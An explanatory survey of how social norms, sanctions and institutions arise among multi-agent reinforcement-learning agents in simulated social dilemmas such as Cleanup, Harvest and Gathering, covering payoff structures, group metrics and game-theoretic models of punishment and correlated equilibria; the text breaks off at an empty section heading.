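# How pro-social norms and institutions emerge among reinforcement-learning agents

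## Norms, institutions and social dilemmas among learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each one's actions affect what the others experience. To study cooperation, researchers build a small simulated world, usually a grid that looks like an early video game, in which each agent earns more by acting selfishly but all earn less if they all do so. They let the agents learn over thousands of rounds and look for anything that resembles a social norm, a division of labour or a market. When one appears, they usually say that it emerged. How much that word means depends on how much of the result they had already built into the world or the agents, which varies greatly between simulations.

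Researchers use the simulations as simplified models of how human groups came to cooperate, and to develop AI systems that will have to share roads, markets and networks with people and each other.

### Learning agents in a shared world

At each step a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions (strictly, into probabilities of actions), and learning adjusts the policy so that more reward comes in over time. In one common method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward that follows if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After every step it shifts the estimate towards what actually happened:

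$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one so that it keeps exploring. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the estimates, which lets the agent work directly from the pixels of a game screen.

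A Markov game extends this to several agents. It has a set of states, an observation function that gives each agent its own partial view of the state, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that turns the current state and everyone's joint action into the next state (possibly with some chance involved), and a separate reward function for each agent. Write $r_{i,t}$ for the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$. The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, in which each later reward counts for a little less:

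$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \gamma^3\, r_{i,3} + \cdots\right]$$

With a typical discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. An agent that ruins a resource it will need much later therefore gives the loss very little weight. It also has to work out which of several hundred earlier actions caused the loss, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

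Many of the simulations use independent learners. Each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. This is a strong simplification because the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing and the assumptions behind single-agent methods no longer hold. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, accept this because they want to describe what social effects follow when every agent uses a given learning rule, rather than which rule an agent ought to use. They call the independence assumption a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about how another one learns.

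### Greed, fear and the social dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players who each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe it. $R$ is the reward each player gets when both cooperate and $P$ the punishment each gets when both defect. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff $S$ and the defector gets the temptation $T$. The game is a social dilemma when:

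1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. $2R > T + S$: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. Either $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The last condition creates the incentive to defect. Greed means that a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating in return. Fear means that a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. Greed alone, fear alone, and both together give three famous games, which Leibo and colleagues illustrated with the payoffs below.

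| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome, so each player wants the other to give way. The stag hunt is the mildest of the three, because nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The only obstacle is doubt about whether the partner will cooperate. These games therefore need different remedies. Punishing free-riding counters greed, but it does little for two players who would both gladly cooperate and cannot count on each other.

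In practice, cooperation is rarely a single choice. A fisher who conserves the stock does so over many trips, to varying degrees, while seeing some of what other fishers do. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, which consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. The researcher labels the policies by choosing a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires a beam at its rival, and setting a threshold on it. Policies in the middle may belong to neither set. The researcher then plays policies from the two sets against each other, uses the resulting returns as $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$, and checks whether they satisfy the same inequalities.

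Payoff tables become unwieldy with more than two players, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a Schelling diagram instead. It plots what a player would earn by cooperating and by defecting for each number of cooperators among the other players. Fear means that a player earns more by defecting when few others cooperate, and greed means that a player earns more by defecting when many do. To draw the curves with agents that reliably cooperated or defected, they altered the environment, removing some agents' ability to do the cooperative work or blocking some from overharvesting.

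### Cleanup and Harvest

Two worlds recur throughout this literature, one for each of the classic kinds of group dilemma.

Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which somebody must give something up to provide a benefit everyone shares. Agents collect apples in an orchard watered by a river some distance away. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level none grow at all. Every episode begins just past that level, so somebody has to leave the orchard and clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, while the agents who stay behind eat the apples it makes possible. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river.

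Harvest is a commons problem in which agents share apples that regrow without any work, and each agent is tempted to take too many. Apples grow back only near other apples, and they return faster when more are nearby. Hughes and colleagues set the chance of regrowth on an empty spot at 0.05 per step if there are three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and zero if there are none. On average, an apple returns after about 20 steps in a full patch and about 200 steps beside a single remaining apple. A stripped patch stays empty until the episode ends and the map resets. To cooperate, an agent must leave some apples unpicked, even though a neighbour may then take them.

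Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used settings that have since become common. Five agents play for 1,000 steps, each sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares around it, and each apple gives a reward of 1. An agent can also fire a tagging beam at another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and gives the target a severe penalty of 50.

Punishment works differently in other versions. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the forerunner of Harvest, in which the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps but takes no points from anyone. The target loses the chance to eat, and the user loses a little time aiming. Perolat and colleagues thought this more realistic than a fine because it affects play itself and not just the score. It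 also gives the user a selfish reason to fire, since removing a rival leaves more apples to eat. Two studies of "punishment in Harvest" may therefore involve rather different acts.

### Four measures of a group

A single agent's score shows little about how a group is doing. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures of group performance. Let $N$ agents play for $T$ steps, where $T$ no longer denotes the temptation payoff, and let $R^i$ be agent $i$'s total reward.

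Efficiency is the collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards in an episode, divided by the number of steps:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right]$$

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality in economics:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$$

The equality measure equals 1 when all agents earn the same and 0.2 when one agent out of five takes everything. The formula is valid only when rewards are not negative, and a fine of 50 can easily make them negative.

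Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive. With $t^i$ as the mean step at which agent $i$ collects a positive reward,

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right]$$

A group that eats at an even pace through 1,000 steps scores about 500, while one that eats everything on the map at an even pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100.

Peace is the average number of agents who are in play and not in time-out:

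$$P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i\sum_t I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent is in time-out at that step and 0 otherwise. This only makes sense with a time-out beam. Hughes and colleagues, who used fines, kept the other three measures and for Cleanup added a count of the waste squares that agents cleaned.

The measures can move in opposite directions. A group may be peaceful but collect little food, or be productive because one agent keeps the others away from the trees. Claims that agents "learned to cooperate" often rest on efficiency alone, which can rise for reasons unrelated to a norm.

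### Norms, sanctions and institutions

"Norm" has different meanings in different fields. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) collects definitions from sociology, law, logic and game theory, and repeats a useful distinction between conventions and essential norms. A convention settles a matter on which people's interests don't conflict, such as which side of the road to drive on. It needs no enforcement because everyone wants to do what everyone else does. An essential norm requires people to put the group's interest ahead of their own, such as by carrying litter to a bin, so it needs some kind of pressure behind it.

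Simulations of social dilemmas are mostly designed to study essential norms. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) defined norms in a form that a machine can learn. A norm classifies behaviour as approved or disapproved, and other agents enforce it through sanctions, which are acts that reward or punish an agent for its behaviour. In a grid world, the sanction is nearly always a hit from the beam, but agents also fire beams at rivals simply to get at the apples, so it can be unclear whether a hit is a sanction. Vinitsky and colleagues stipulated which events count as sanctions. They then checked whether agents hit one another more often for departing from the group's prevailing behaviour, which is better evidence of a norm than the total number of hits.

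An institution is a lasting set of rules or commitments that shapes later interactions, such as a market, a contract system or a tax. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use the word more widely in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, counting norms as informal, decentralised institutions. They note that most people use the term for more elaborate arrangements that assign roles, powers and resources. They add that institutions range from emergent to designed, and that an institution that began by trial and error may later become formal and designed.

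Any norm that requires work faces a free-rider problem, because agents are tempted to benefit from others' work without contributing, and a start-up problem, because it is hard to get enough agents to begin the same effort at once. Vinitsky and colleagues built a variant of Cleanup that contains both. The river holds two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if one kind clearly outweighs the other, so agents that clean both equally get nothing. Early in learning, hardly any agent works consistently at either kind, and an agent that starts alone wastes its time, which is the fear motive in the stag hunt game. Once most agents are working, apples are plentiful and an agent gets the most reward by staying in the orchard, which is the greed motive in the game of chicken.

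In learning theory, an inductive bias is a built-in or inherited tendency that makes a learner acquire some behaviours more readily than others. The most important inductive bias for cooperation is a social preference, a term in the agent's objective that depends on how other agents are doing, such as a penalty for earning more or less than they do.

### From conventions to deep learning agents

The earliest work concerned conventions. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, defined conventions within game theory and asked when it is individually rational to adopt one. Roughly, a convention counts as rational if the game guarantees its players more with the convention than without it. They also simulated how a population might arrive at a convention without a legislator. In one of their update rules, highest cumulative reward, an agent switches to whichever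 action has earned it the most so far.

Ten years later, Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, contrasted such bottom-up norms with social laws imposed from above. Their agents learned from repeated encounters with other members of the society. A year after that, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) stressed that this differs from learning against one fixed opponent, because each agent must find a policy that suits a whole population of agents who are also learning. They asked when everyone would settle on the same option if several were equally good, and they also mixed agents with different learning methods.

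Later studies added complications one at a time. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* used a Markov game that repeats whenever the agents fail to resolve a conflict, and found that conventions formed but their stability depended on the payoffs. In *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, Vouros (2015) had agents with several roles agree on when to schedule joint tasks, and explicitly used "norm" to mean a convention rather than an obligation. Agents in this tradition mostly chose from a few options and did not have to learn how to carry out their choices.

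In 2017, Leibo and colleagues and then Perolat and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train neural-network agents in grid worlds. These agents have to learn to walk, aim and eat before they can cooperate, so how hard a behaviour is to learn helps explain whether it spreads. Researchers still use this approach. *SocialJax* (2025) is an evaluation suite for sequential social dilemmas, and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, tries to connect the deep learning experiments to an older theory that treats norms as correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light.

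*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) is a manifesto for the field by some of the same researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They argue that an agent alone in a fixed environment stops learning once it has solved it, and that researchers cannot keep building new environments by hand. Other learners supply new problems, because each time one of them changes its behaviour, the others face a different task. The researchers call the resulting sequence an autocurriculum. On this view, an institution is an innovation by the group rather than by any one member, since nobody can save a commons by restraining only themselves. Solving one dilemma this way also creates another, because somebody has to enforce the institution and everyone would prefer that somebody else did it. The researchers concede that an autocurriculum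 may just cycle through the same problems.

### What the research is for

Hughes and colleagues aim to find the inductive biases in individual people that lead to cooperation in groups. They also aim to build agents with those biases, hoping the agents will handle group tasks in a human-like way.

An engineer might object that if the goal is a group that does well, every agent could be rewarded for the group's total. Hughes and colleagues answer that this assumes away what they want to explain, which is a fair reply for a model of human society but doesn't help an engineer. Their other reasons are more relevant to engineering. An agent with a shared reward gets credit for what others did, which makes learning harder as the group grows. Agents trained this way also adapt to the particular partners they trained with. And the total may be unavailable, for instance for privacy reasons. Vinitsky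 and colleagues give the example of driverless cars from competing companies. Everyone on the road can hear a horn, but the companies will not publish their cars' reward functions and human drivers could not publish theirs.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues called for research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They sorted the abilities required into understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments, and building institutions. They distinguished cooperation, which they called "horizontal" because it involves parties with different interests that all count, from the "vertical" problem of aligning a machine with the person it serves. They also argued that machine learning researchers had focused too much on games such as chess and go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. By their count, 10 to 15 per cent of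 machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They warned that agents that cooperate well can also collude, exclude outsiders and coerce.

### What the designers supply

A cooperative tendency built in by hand is fine for an engineer if it works, but it may be the very thing that someone studying the origin of norms wants to explain. It therefore matters whether the designers built in the content of a norm, the motive to enforce it, or the payoff for enforcing it.

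Motive and payoff are easy to confuse, because to the learning algorithm they look alike. Wang and colleagues write the reward that drives learning as a sum,

$$r_i = r_i^{E} + u_i$$

in which $r_i^E$ is what the world pays agent $i$ (apples eaten, fines suffered) and $u_i$ is an internal term that stands for its social preferences. A payoff for enforcement sits in the first term and a motive in the second. The algorithm simply adds them. The difference lies in what they represent, and in the bookkeeping: Vinitsky and colleagues count the cost of punishments in the collective return but leave the internal term out.

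In some simulations, the designers decide which behaviour is wrong and give every agent the means to recognise it. Vinitsky and colleagues contrast their own agent with earlier work by Köster and colleagues that did this with a "hand-crafted" classifier of approved and disapproved behaviour. Obedience and enforcement can emerge in such a simulation, so it can show how a rule takes hold or how having it affects what agents learn. It cannot show how agents might arrive at the rule themselves, because the designers supplied it.

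Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a motive to side with the group. Each agent learns to predict, from a public record of past sanctions, what the group would punish. It then receives an internal reward for punishing something the group would probably punish too, and an internal penalty for punishing anything else. The agents learn for themselves what to disapprove of, and a group may settle on a rule that suits none of its members. Because the agents have the motive from the start, the experiment doesn't explain why any creature would have it.

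The 2019 manifesto by Leibo and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook what was built into the agents. It cites the Harvest experiments of Hughes and colleagues as a hint of an emergent institution, because some agents learned to police those who took too much. But those agents had a built-in aversion to earning less than others, and learned only whom to fine and when. Wang and colleagues tried to remove this kind of hand-crafting by letting the social preference evolve, though they still had to choose the conditions of selection.

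The payoff from punishing is the least conspicuous of the three because it is built into the rules of the environment. With the fining beam of Hughes and colleagues, a purely selfish agent loses a point whenever it hits another agent and gets nothing back directly, so any regular punishment needs a further explanation. With the time-out beam of Perolat and colleagues, hitting a rival can gain an agent more apples. If agents in that environment learn to fire at each other, they have learned a profitable habit, which may also affect the apple stock. Whether it is also a norm depends on whether they fire more in response to some kinds of behaviour than others, which a count of shots does not show.

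Even when none of the three is built in, an environment's design can still give agents social information. In Vinitsky and colleagues' variant of Cleanup, an agent takes on the colour of the pollution it last cleaned and turns grey when it eats, so others nearby can see who is free-riding. Human groups have to identify free-riders through observation and gossip, and they often get it wrong.

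## Theory: when a norm can hold among self-interested agents

Models simple enough to solve on paper can show whether any self-interested agent has a reason to break a norm that most agents follow. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* divides the game theory of norms into two approaches. In one, sanctions change the payoffs so that agents do better by cooperating. In the other, the payoffs stay the same, but the game has several stable outcomes, some much worse than others, and the norm is public knowledge that lets the players coordinate on a good one.

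### The cost of punishing

Punishment deters an agent when its chance times its size exceeds the gain from defecting. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, modelled this for groups of $N$ people. Cooperating costs $C$ and adds $B$ to a pot that the whole group shares equally. Every punisher then takes $\rho$ from each defector and pays $\phi$ to do so. If a fraction $p$ of people are punishers and nobody makes mistakes, cooperating pays better than defecting when

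$$N p \rho > C$$

In a group of 20 with $C = 5$ and $\rho = 1$, more than a quarter of the members must be willing to punish.

Punishers earn less than agents who cooperate but never punish, because both benefit from an orderly group but only punishers lose $\phi$. Theorists call the cooperators who never punish second-order free riders. As they spread, punishment dwindles and defecting again earns more than cooperating. The group could punish second-order free riders too, but that would also lower the payoff of whoever did the punishing.

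The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. Each of 20 agents had two inherited traits, boldness and vengefulness. Whenever an agent could defect, the program drew a probability $S$ that any given other agent would see it, and the agent defected if its boldness exceeded $S$. A defector gained 3 points and every other agent lost 1. A witness punished the defector with a probability equal to the witness's vengefulness. If it did, the defector lost 9 points and the witness lost 2. After every four rounds, the most successful agents left two copies and the least successful left none. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse. He then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish, with the same point losses for punished and punisher. The norm took hold in all five of his runs with the metanorm, each 100 generations long.

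Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times, for a million generations each. After 100 generations the metanorm had nearly always worked, as Axelrod reported, but in the long run the norm usually collapsed.

The norm collapsed because it deterred all defections except those least likely to be seen. Selection depends on how an agent scores relative to the others. A defector gains 3 points and each other agent loses 1, which gives the defector a lead of 4. Each of the 19 other agents sees the defection with probability $S$. If everyone is fully vengeful, each agent that sees it takes 9 points from the defector and loses 2 points itself. The expected lead disappears when $4 = S(19 \times 9 - 2)$, so boldness settles at 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent, and agents defect only when hardly anyone is likely to notice. But in this model,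 a witness who fails to punish is also seen with probability $S$. With $S$ at 1 per cent, that witness expects to lose $18 \times 0.01 \times 9$, or about 1.6 points, to the metanorm, while punishing would lose it 2. Lenient agents therefore do better, so vengefulness declines and boldness eventually returns. Galan and Izquierdo found that raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost all runs, because agents then broke it often enough to keep vengefulness from declining.

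The metanorm also depended on odd payoffs. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo reasonably argued that people rarely scold a colleague for not scolding a latecomer, and when they cut both metanorm payoffs to a tenth, the norm quickly collapsed. Axelrod had also used a single trait for punishing defectors and punishing non-punishers. With two separate traits, agents could punish defectors without punishing non-punishers, and Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm would then last. Axelrod's agents evolved their level of vengefulness, but he had built in the link between the two kinds of punishment.

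### Why punishment can hold up almost anything

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that a rule can be stable almost regardless of its content if people punish those who break it, those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and those who fail to punish the non-punishers.

The benefit $B$ does not appear in Henrich and Boyd's inequality, because defectors get the same share of the pot as everyone else. If $B$ were zero or negative, the threat would deter defection just as well. The cost $C$ could be that of digging an irrigation ditch or of undergoing a painful and pointless initiation rite. So the fact that agents in a simulation enforce a rule is not evidence that the rule benefits them.

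An endless chain of punishers is hard to believe in, and Henrich and Boyd thought it looked "like a mathematical trick". Their alternative relies on how people learn from each other. People in their model tend to copy whoever is doing well, but also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. If a fraction $p$ of the population has a trait, its change from one round of copying to the next is

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\left[(1-\alpha)D + \alpha(2p-1)\right]$$

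where $D$ is the payoff advantage of having the trait, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the weight on conformity. The conformist term is positive when more than half the population has the trait and negative when less than half does.

Conformity can hardly sustain costly cooperation without punishers, because $\alpha$ would have to exceed 0.5, and then no new practice could spread, however useful. Sustaining punishment takes much less conformity. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers have almost nobody to punish, so they earn only slightly less than second-order free riders. If people fail to cooperate by mistake with a small probability $e$, the conformity needed is roughly $e\phi/\rho$. If they make mistakes 5 per cent of the time and punishing costs the punisher half of what it costs the target, $\alpha$ need only be about 0.025. Each further level of punishment is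 needed less often, so with enough levels any amount of conformity, however weak, is sufficient.

This explains how enforcement lasts, but it assumes that cooperation and punishment are already common. Conformity also protects any common behavior, including bad rules, so Henrich and Boyd turned to competition between groups to explain why good rules might win out. Independent learners don't copy anyone, so they have no equivalent of $\alpha$. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents an internal reward for siding with the group's disapproval, which plays much the same role as $\alpha$.

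### Acting on a shared signal

Some norms need no punishment. The game of chicken, for example, can describe two drivers approaching a crossing. With the payoffs used earlier, each driver gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both go and crash. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1.

If the drivers can't coordinate, the symmetric solution is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both randomise independently and neither can do better by changing only their own odds of stopping. Each stops half the time, so they crash in a quarter of encounters, and each gets an average payoff of 2.

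Now add a traffic light. With probability $b$ it shows red to both drivers, and otherwise it shows green to one of them, chosen at random, and red to the other. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red. If the other obeys, going pays 4 and stopping pays 3, so the driver goes. A driver who sees red is less certain, because the other may have either colour. The chance that the other also has red is

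$$q = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)/2} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

The average payoff is then $3q + (1-q)$ for stopping and $4q$ for going. Stopping is at least as good only if $q \le 1/2$, which means $b \le 1/3$. If the light showed red to both drivers half the time, $q$ would be 2/3, and the average payoff would be 2.67 for running the red light and 2.33 for stopping.

At $b = 1/3$ the three possible displays are equally likely, so a driver's average payoff is the mean of 3, 4 and 1, or 2.67. An ordinary light that never shows red to both drivers would give an average of 2.5. Both averages are higher than the 2 that each driver gets without a light. If both drivers always stopped, each would get 3, but no light can bring that about, because a driver who knew the other was certain to stop would go.

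In a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann, each player follows a rule for acting on a signal, the players' signals are statistically linked, and nobody gains by departing from the rule while the others follow it. Gintis argued in *Social norms as choreography* that this describes social norms better than Nash equilibrium does. He thought Nash equilibrium requires players to know more about each other than is plausible, whereas a correlated equilibrium requires common expectations, which a culture can provide.

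That leaves open how a population comes to share a reading of the signal. Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, proposed that norms compete. In their model a norm has two parts, a prescription for one's own behaviour and a description of how others behave. In the crossing game each part can be any of four rules (obey the light, do the opposite, always stop, always go), which makes 16 norms. Morsky and Akçay sorted norms by increasingly demanding tests, which the examples here apply to the crossing with $b$ below 1/3.

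| Class of norm | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Null | The prescription is not the best reply to the description | Always stop, expecting others always to stop |
| Rational | The prescription is the best reply to the description | Always go, expecting others always to stop |
| Empirically validatable | It is also the best reply to what followers of some rational norm really do | The same norm, among drivers who always stop because they expect others to go |
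| Consistent | It is the best reply to other followers of the same norm | Obey the light, expecting others to obey it |
| Evolutionarily stable | No rival norm can spread from small numbers | Obey the light, expecting others to obey it |

A driver with a null norm ignores it and plays the mixed Nash strategy. Puelma Touzel, who restated the theory in the notation of Markov games, counts 12 of the 16 norms as rational and excludes only those that prescribe always stopping. This seems inconsistent with the definition, since always stopping is the best reply to drivers who always go. Excluding these norms doesn't affect whether obeying the light is stable, because a driver who always stops among law-abiding drivers gets an average payoff of 2.33, less than their 2.67.

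Norms then spread through imitation. Agents meet in pairs, compare payoffs and adopt the norm of whichever did better. In a large population this gives the replicator dynamics, a standard equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\dot{x}_n = x_n\left[f_n(x) - \bar{f}(x)\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is the share of the population that follows norm $n$, $\dot{x}_n$ is its rate of change, $f_n$ is the average payoff of its followers and $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff for everyone. Suppose $b = 1/3$, 90 per cent of drivers obey the light and 10 per cent always go. Those who obey average 2.47. Those who always go average 2.40, because they do as well as anyone when they meet drivers who obey but crash when they meet each other. The population average is 2.46, so the share of drivers who always go shrinks.

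Puelma Touzel found that the mixed Nash strategy, in which everyone ignores the light, is technically stable, but a shift of about a thousandth of the population was enough to end it. When the temptation to go was weak, most starting points led to obeying the light. As the temptation grew and $b$ had to fall to keep stopping rational, a sizeable share of starting points led instead to the opposite norm of going on red and stopping on green.

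Under that norm with $b = 1/3$, both drivers see red a third of the time and crash, and each averages 1.67, less than they would get with no light. Yet neither driver gains by abandoning the norm alone. A shared expectation is enough to keep this bad norm in place, whereas Boyd and Richerson's model needed punishers.

In this theory, agents develop an interpretation of the signal, but the modeller supplies the signal itself and the value of $b$ that makes obedience worthwhile. *How superstitions spread* (2019), a University of Pennsylvania account of Morsky and Akçay's work, emphasises that agents can coordinate without anyone outside directing them. Morsky compares the beliefs to superstitions that "become real because everybody actually follows them". Puelma Touzel sketches a version that also removes the external signal, with agents taking their cues from what other pairs did in the previous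 round. Obeying the signal is stable by construction in that version, so it doesn't explain how such a signal would arise.

A signal cannot make a self-interested player cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives that player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. For the player to cooperate, defecting now has to lower its payoff later.

### Learners that value the future

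In the models so far, behaviour spreads by reproduction or imitation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied agents that each learn only from their own rewards, for instance by Q-learning. They proved that a set of policies is stable under learning if, in every situation an agent can observe, the action its policy prescribes earns it strictly more discounted reward than any other. Small disturbances to the agents' estimates then die away. We can therefore check whether cooperation can last by comparing the discounted reward from following the policy with that from deviating.

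Take a game in which helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the partner a larger benefit $h$. The same two agents play repeatedly, and each remembers only the last round. One cooperative policy is win-stay, lose-shift: help if both players did the same thing last time, and refuse if they did different things. When both follow it, each earns $h - c$ every round. An agent that refuses once gets $h$ in that round. In the next, both refuse and get nothing, and after that they return to cooperation. Only two rounds differ, so cooperating is better when

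$$(h-c) + \gamma(h-c) > h, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > \frac{c}{h-c}$$

With $h = 5$ and $c = 1$, any discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.25 is enough. If the benefit is no more than twice the cost, no discount factor below 1 is enough. Tit-for-tat, the policy of copying the partner's last move, fails the test altogether because a learner facing it does better by always helping or always refusing, depending on $\gamma$.

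Geng and colleagues derived similar conditions for other sources of feedback:

- **Reputation.** Agents help partners in good standing and refuse the rest. If they can observe a partner's standing with probability $q$, this is stable when $\gamma q > c/h$.
- **A world that can deteriorate.** Helping yields $h_A$ in a rich state and $h_B$ in a poor one. Any refusal brings on the poor state, and joint cooperation restores the rich one. Unconditional helping is stable when $\gamma > c/(h_A - h_B)$, even if agents know nothing about each other.
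- **Larger groups.** Each agent's contribution to a common pot is multiplied by $r_A$ in the rich state or $r_B$ in the poor one and shared among $k$ members. Cooperation is stable when $k < r_A + \gamma(r_A - r_B)$, provided that $\gamma(r_A - r_B)$ is at least 1. With their values of 2.8, 1.2 and $\gamma = 0.999$, the limit is four members.

In the reputation case, too, the designers supplied the moral rules, and the agents learned how to act under them. In the accompanying simulation, a fixed rule gives agents a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing. Agents automatically refuse partners with a bad reputation and learn only whether to help those with a good one. Geng and colleagues also tested eight richer predefined rules of judgement, known as the leading eight, and agents that began by always refusing could learn the matching behaviour under each.

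Learners also won't necessarily find a policy just because it is stable. Mutual defection is stable in these repeated games too. Geng and colleagues' agents started out defecting and escaped through chance variation in the samples they learned from. Smaller batches of experience make an agent's estimates noisier, and the noise sometimes leads it to cooperate. This noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, and in a one-off stag hunt, larger batches left agents stuck in defection for longer. Increasing the batch size to make training smoother could therefore make it harder for cooperation to start.

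They also found that agents can appear to cooperate because their estimates of the two actions are biased. In the one-off version of the helping game, refusing always earns a higher reward. Yet two identical Q-learners that start with optimistic estimates and rarely explore can keep helping each other most of the time. With $h = 2$ and $c = 1$, this can happen whenever they explore less than about 29 per cent of the time. An experimenter who saw only the behaviour might well report that cooperation had emerged.

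### From choices to behaviour

Thresholds such as $\gamma > 0.25$ assume that $\gamma$ discounts each round, but in a grid world it discounts each step. Designers commonly set $\gamma$ at 0.99. If an agent's partner needs 200 steps to notice a defection and respond, the effective discount between rounds is $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, which is too low for cooperation to be stable in the example above.

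All these models also treat cooperating, punishing and obeying as single choices that an agent can carry out without error from the start. Galan and Izquierdo's agents always succeed when they try to punish. Geng and colleagues give their agents a label for the state of the world or a partner's reputation, and leave punishment as a separate act for later work. Puelma Touzel assumes that agents have already picked out the relevant signal from their observations, and although the setting is formally a Markov game, the players' actions do not change its state. In Cleanup, actions do change the state, and an agent has to learn how to reach the river, and that cleaning it affects the supply of apples, before it can adopt a rule such as "clean when the others clean".

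## Simulations of agents that learn only from their own reward

Two studies from 2017 showed how independent learners behave when their designers give them no concern for others, no rules and no reward for enforcing rules.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games for pairs of agents. In one, Gathering, both agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were slow to grow back or if a removed agent stayed away for long. They fired less if apples were plentiful, because an agent gains nothing by removing the other when there are more apples than it can collect.

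In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. Raising either this extra reward or the distance led to more joint hunting. The wolves learned either to meet first and then hunt together, or to have one find the prey and wait for the other.

When Leibo and colleagues gave agents larger neural networks, the agents fought more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than eating apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone, so in each game the extra capacity helped with the harder behaviour. A payoff table would not show this difference, since both games can reduce to the same prisoner's dilemma. Giving agents a larger store of recent experience to learn from reduced defection in both games, perhaps because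 it helped them dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack.

Agents that valued the future more defected more in both games. By contrast, patience supports cooperation in the theory of repeated games, because a player's partner remembers the last round and responds to it. Leibo and colleagues' agents chose their actions from the current screen alone, so they could not respond to a partner's earlier defections. Removing a rival also takes time now and brings apples later, which makes it more attractive to a patient agent.

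### Tragedy and territory

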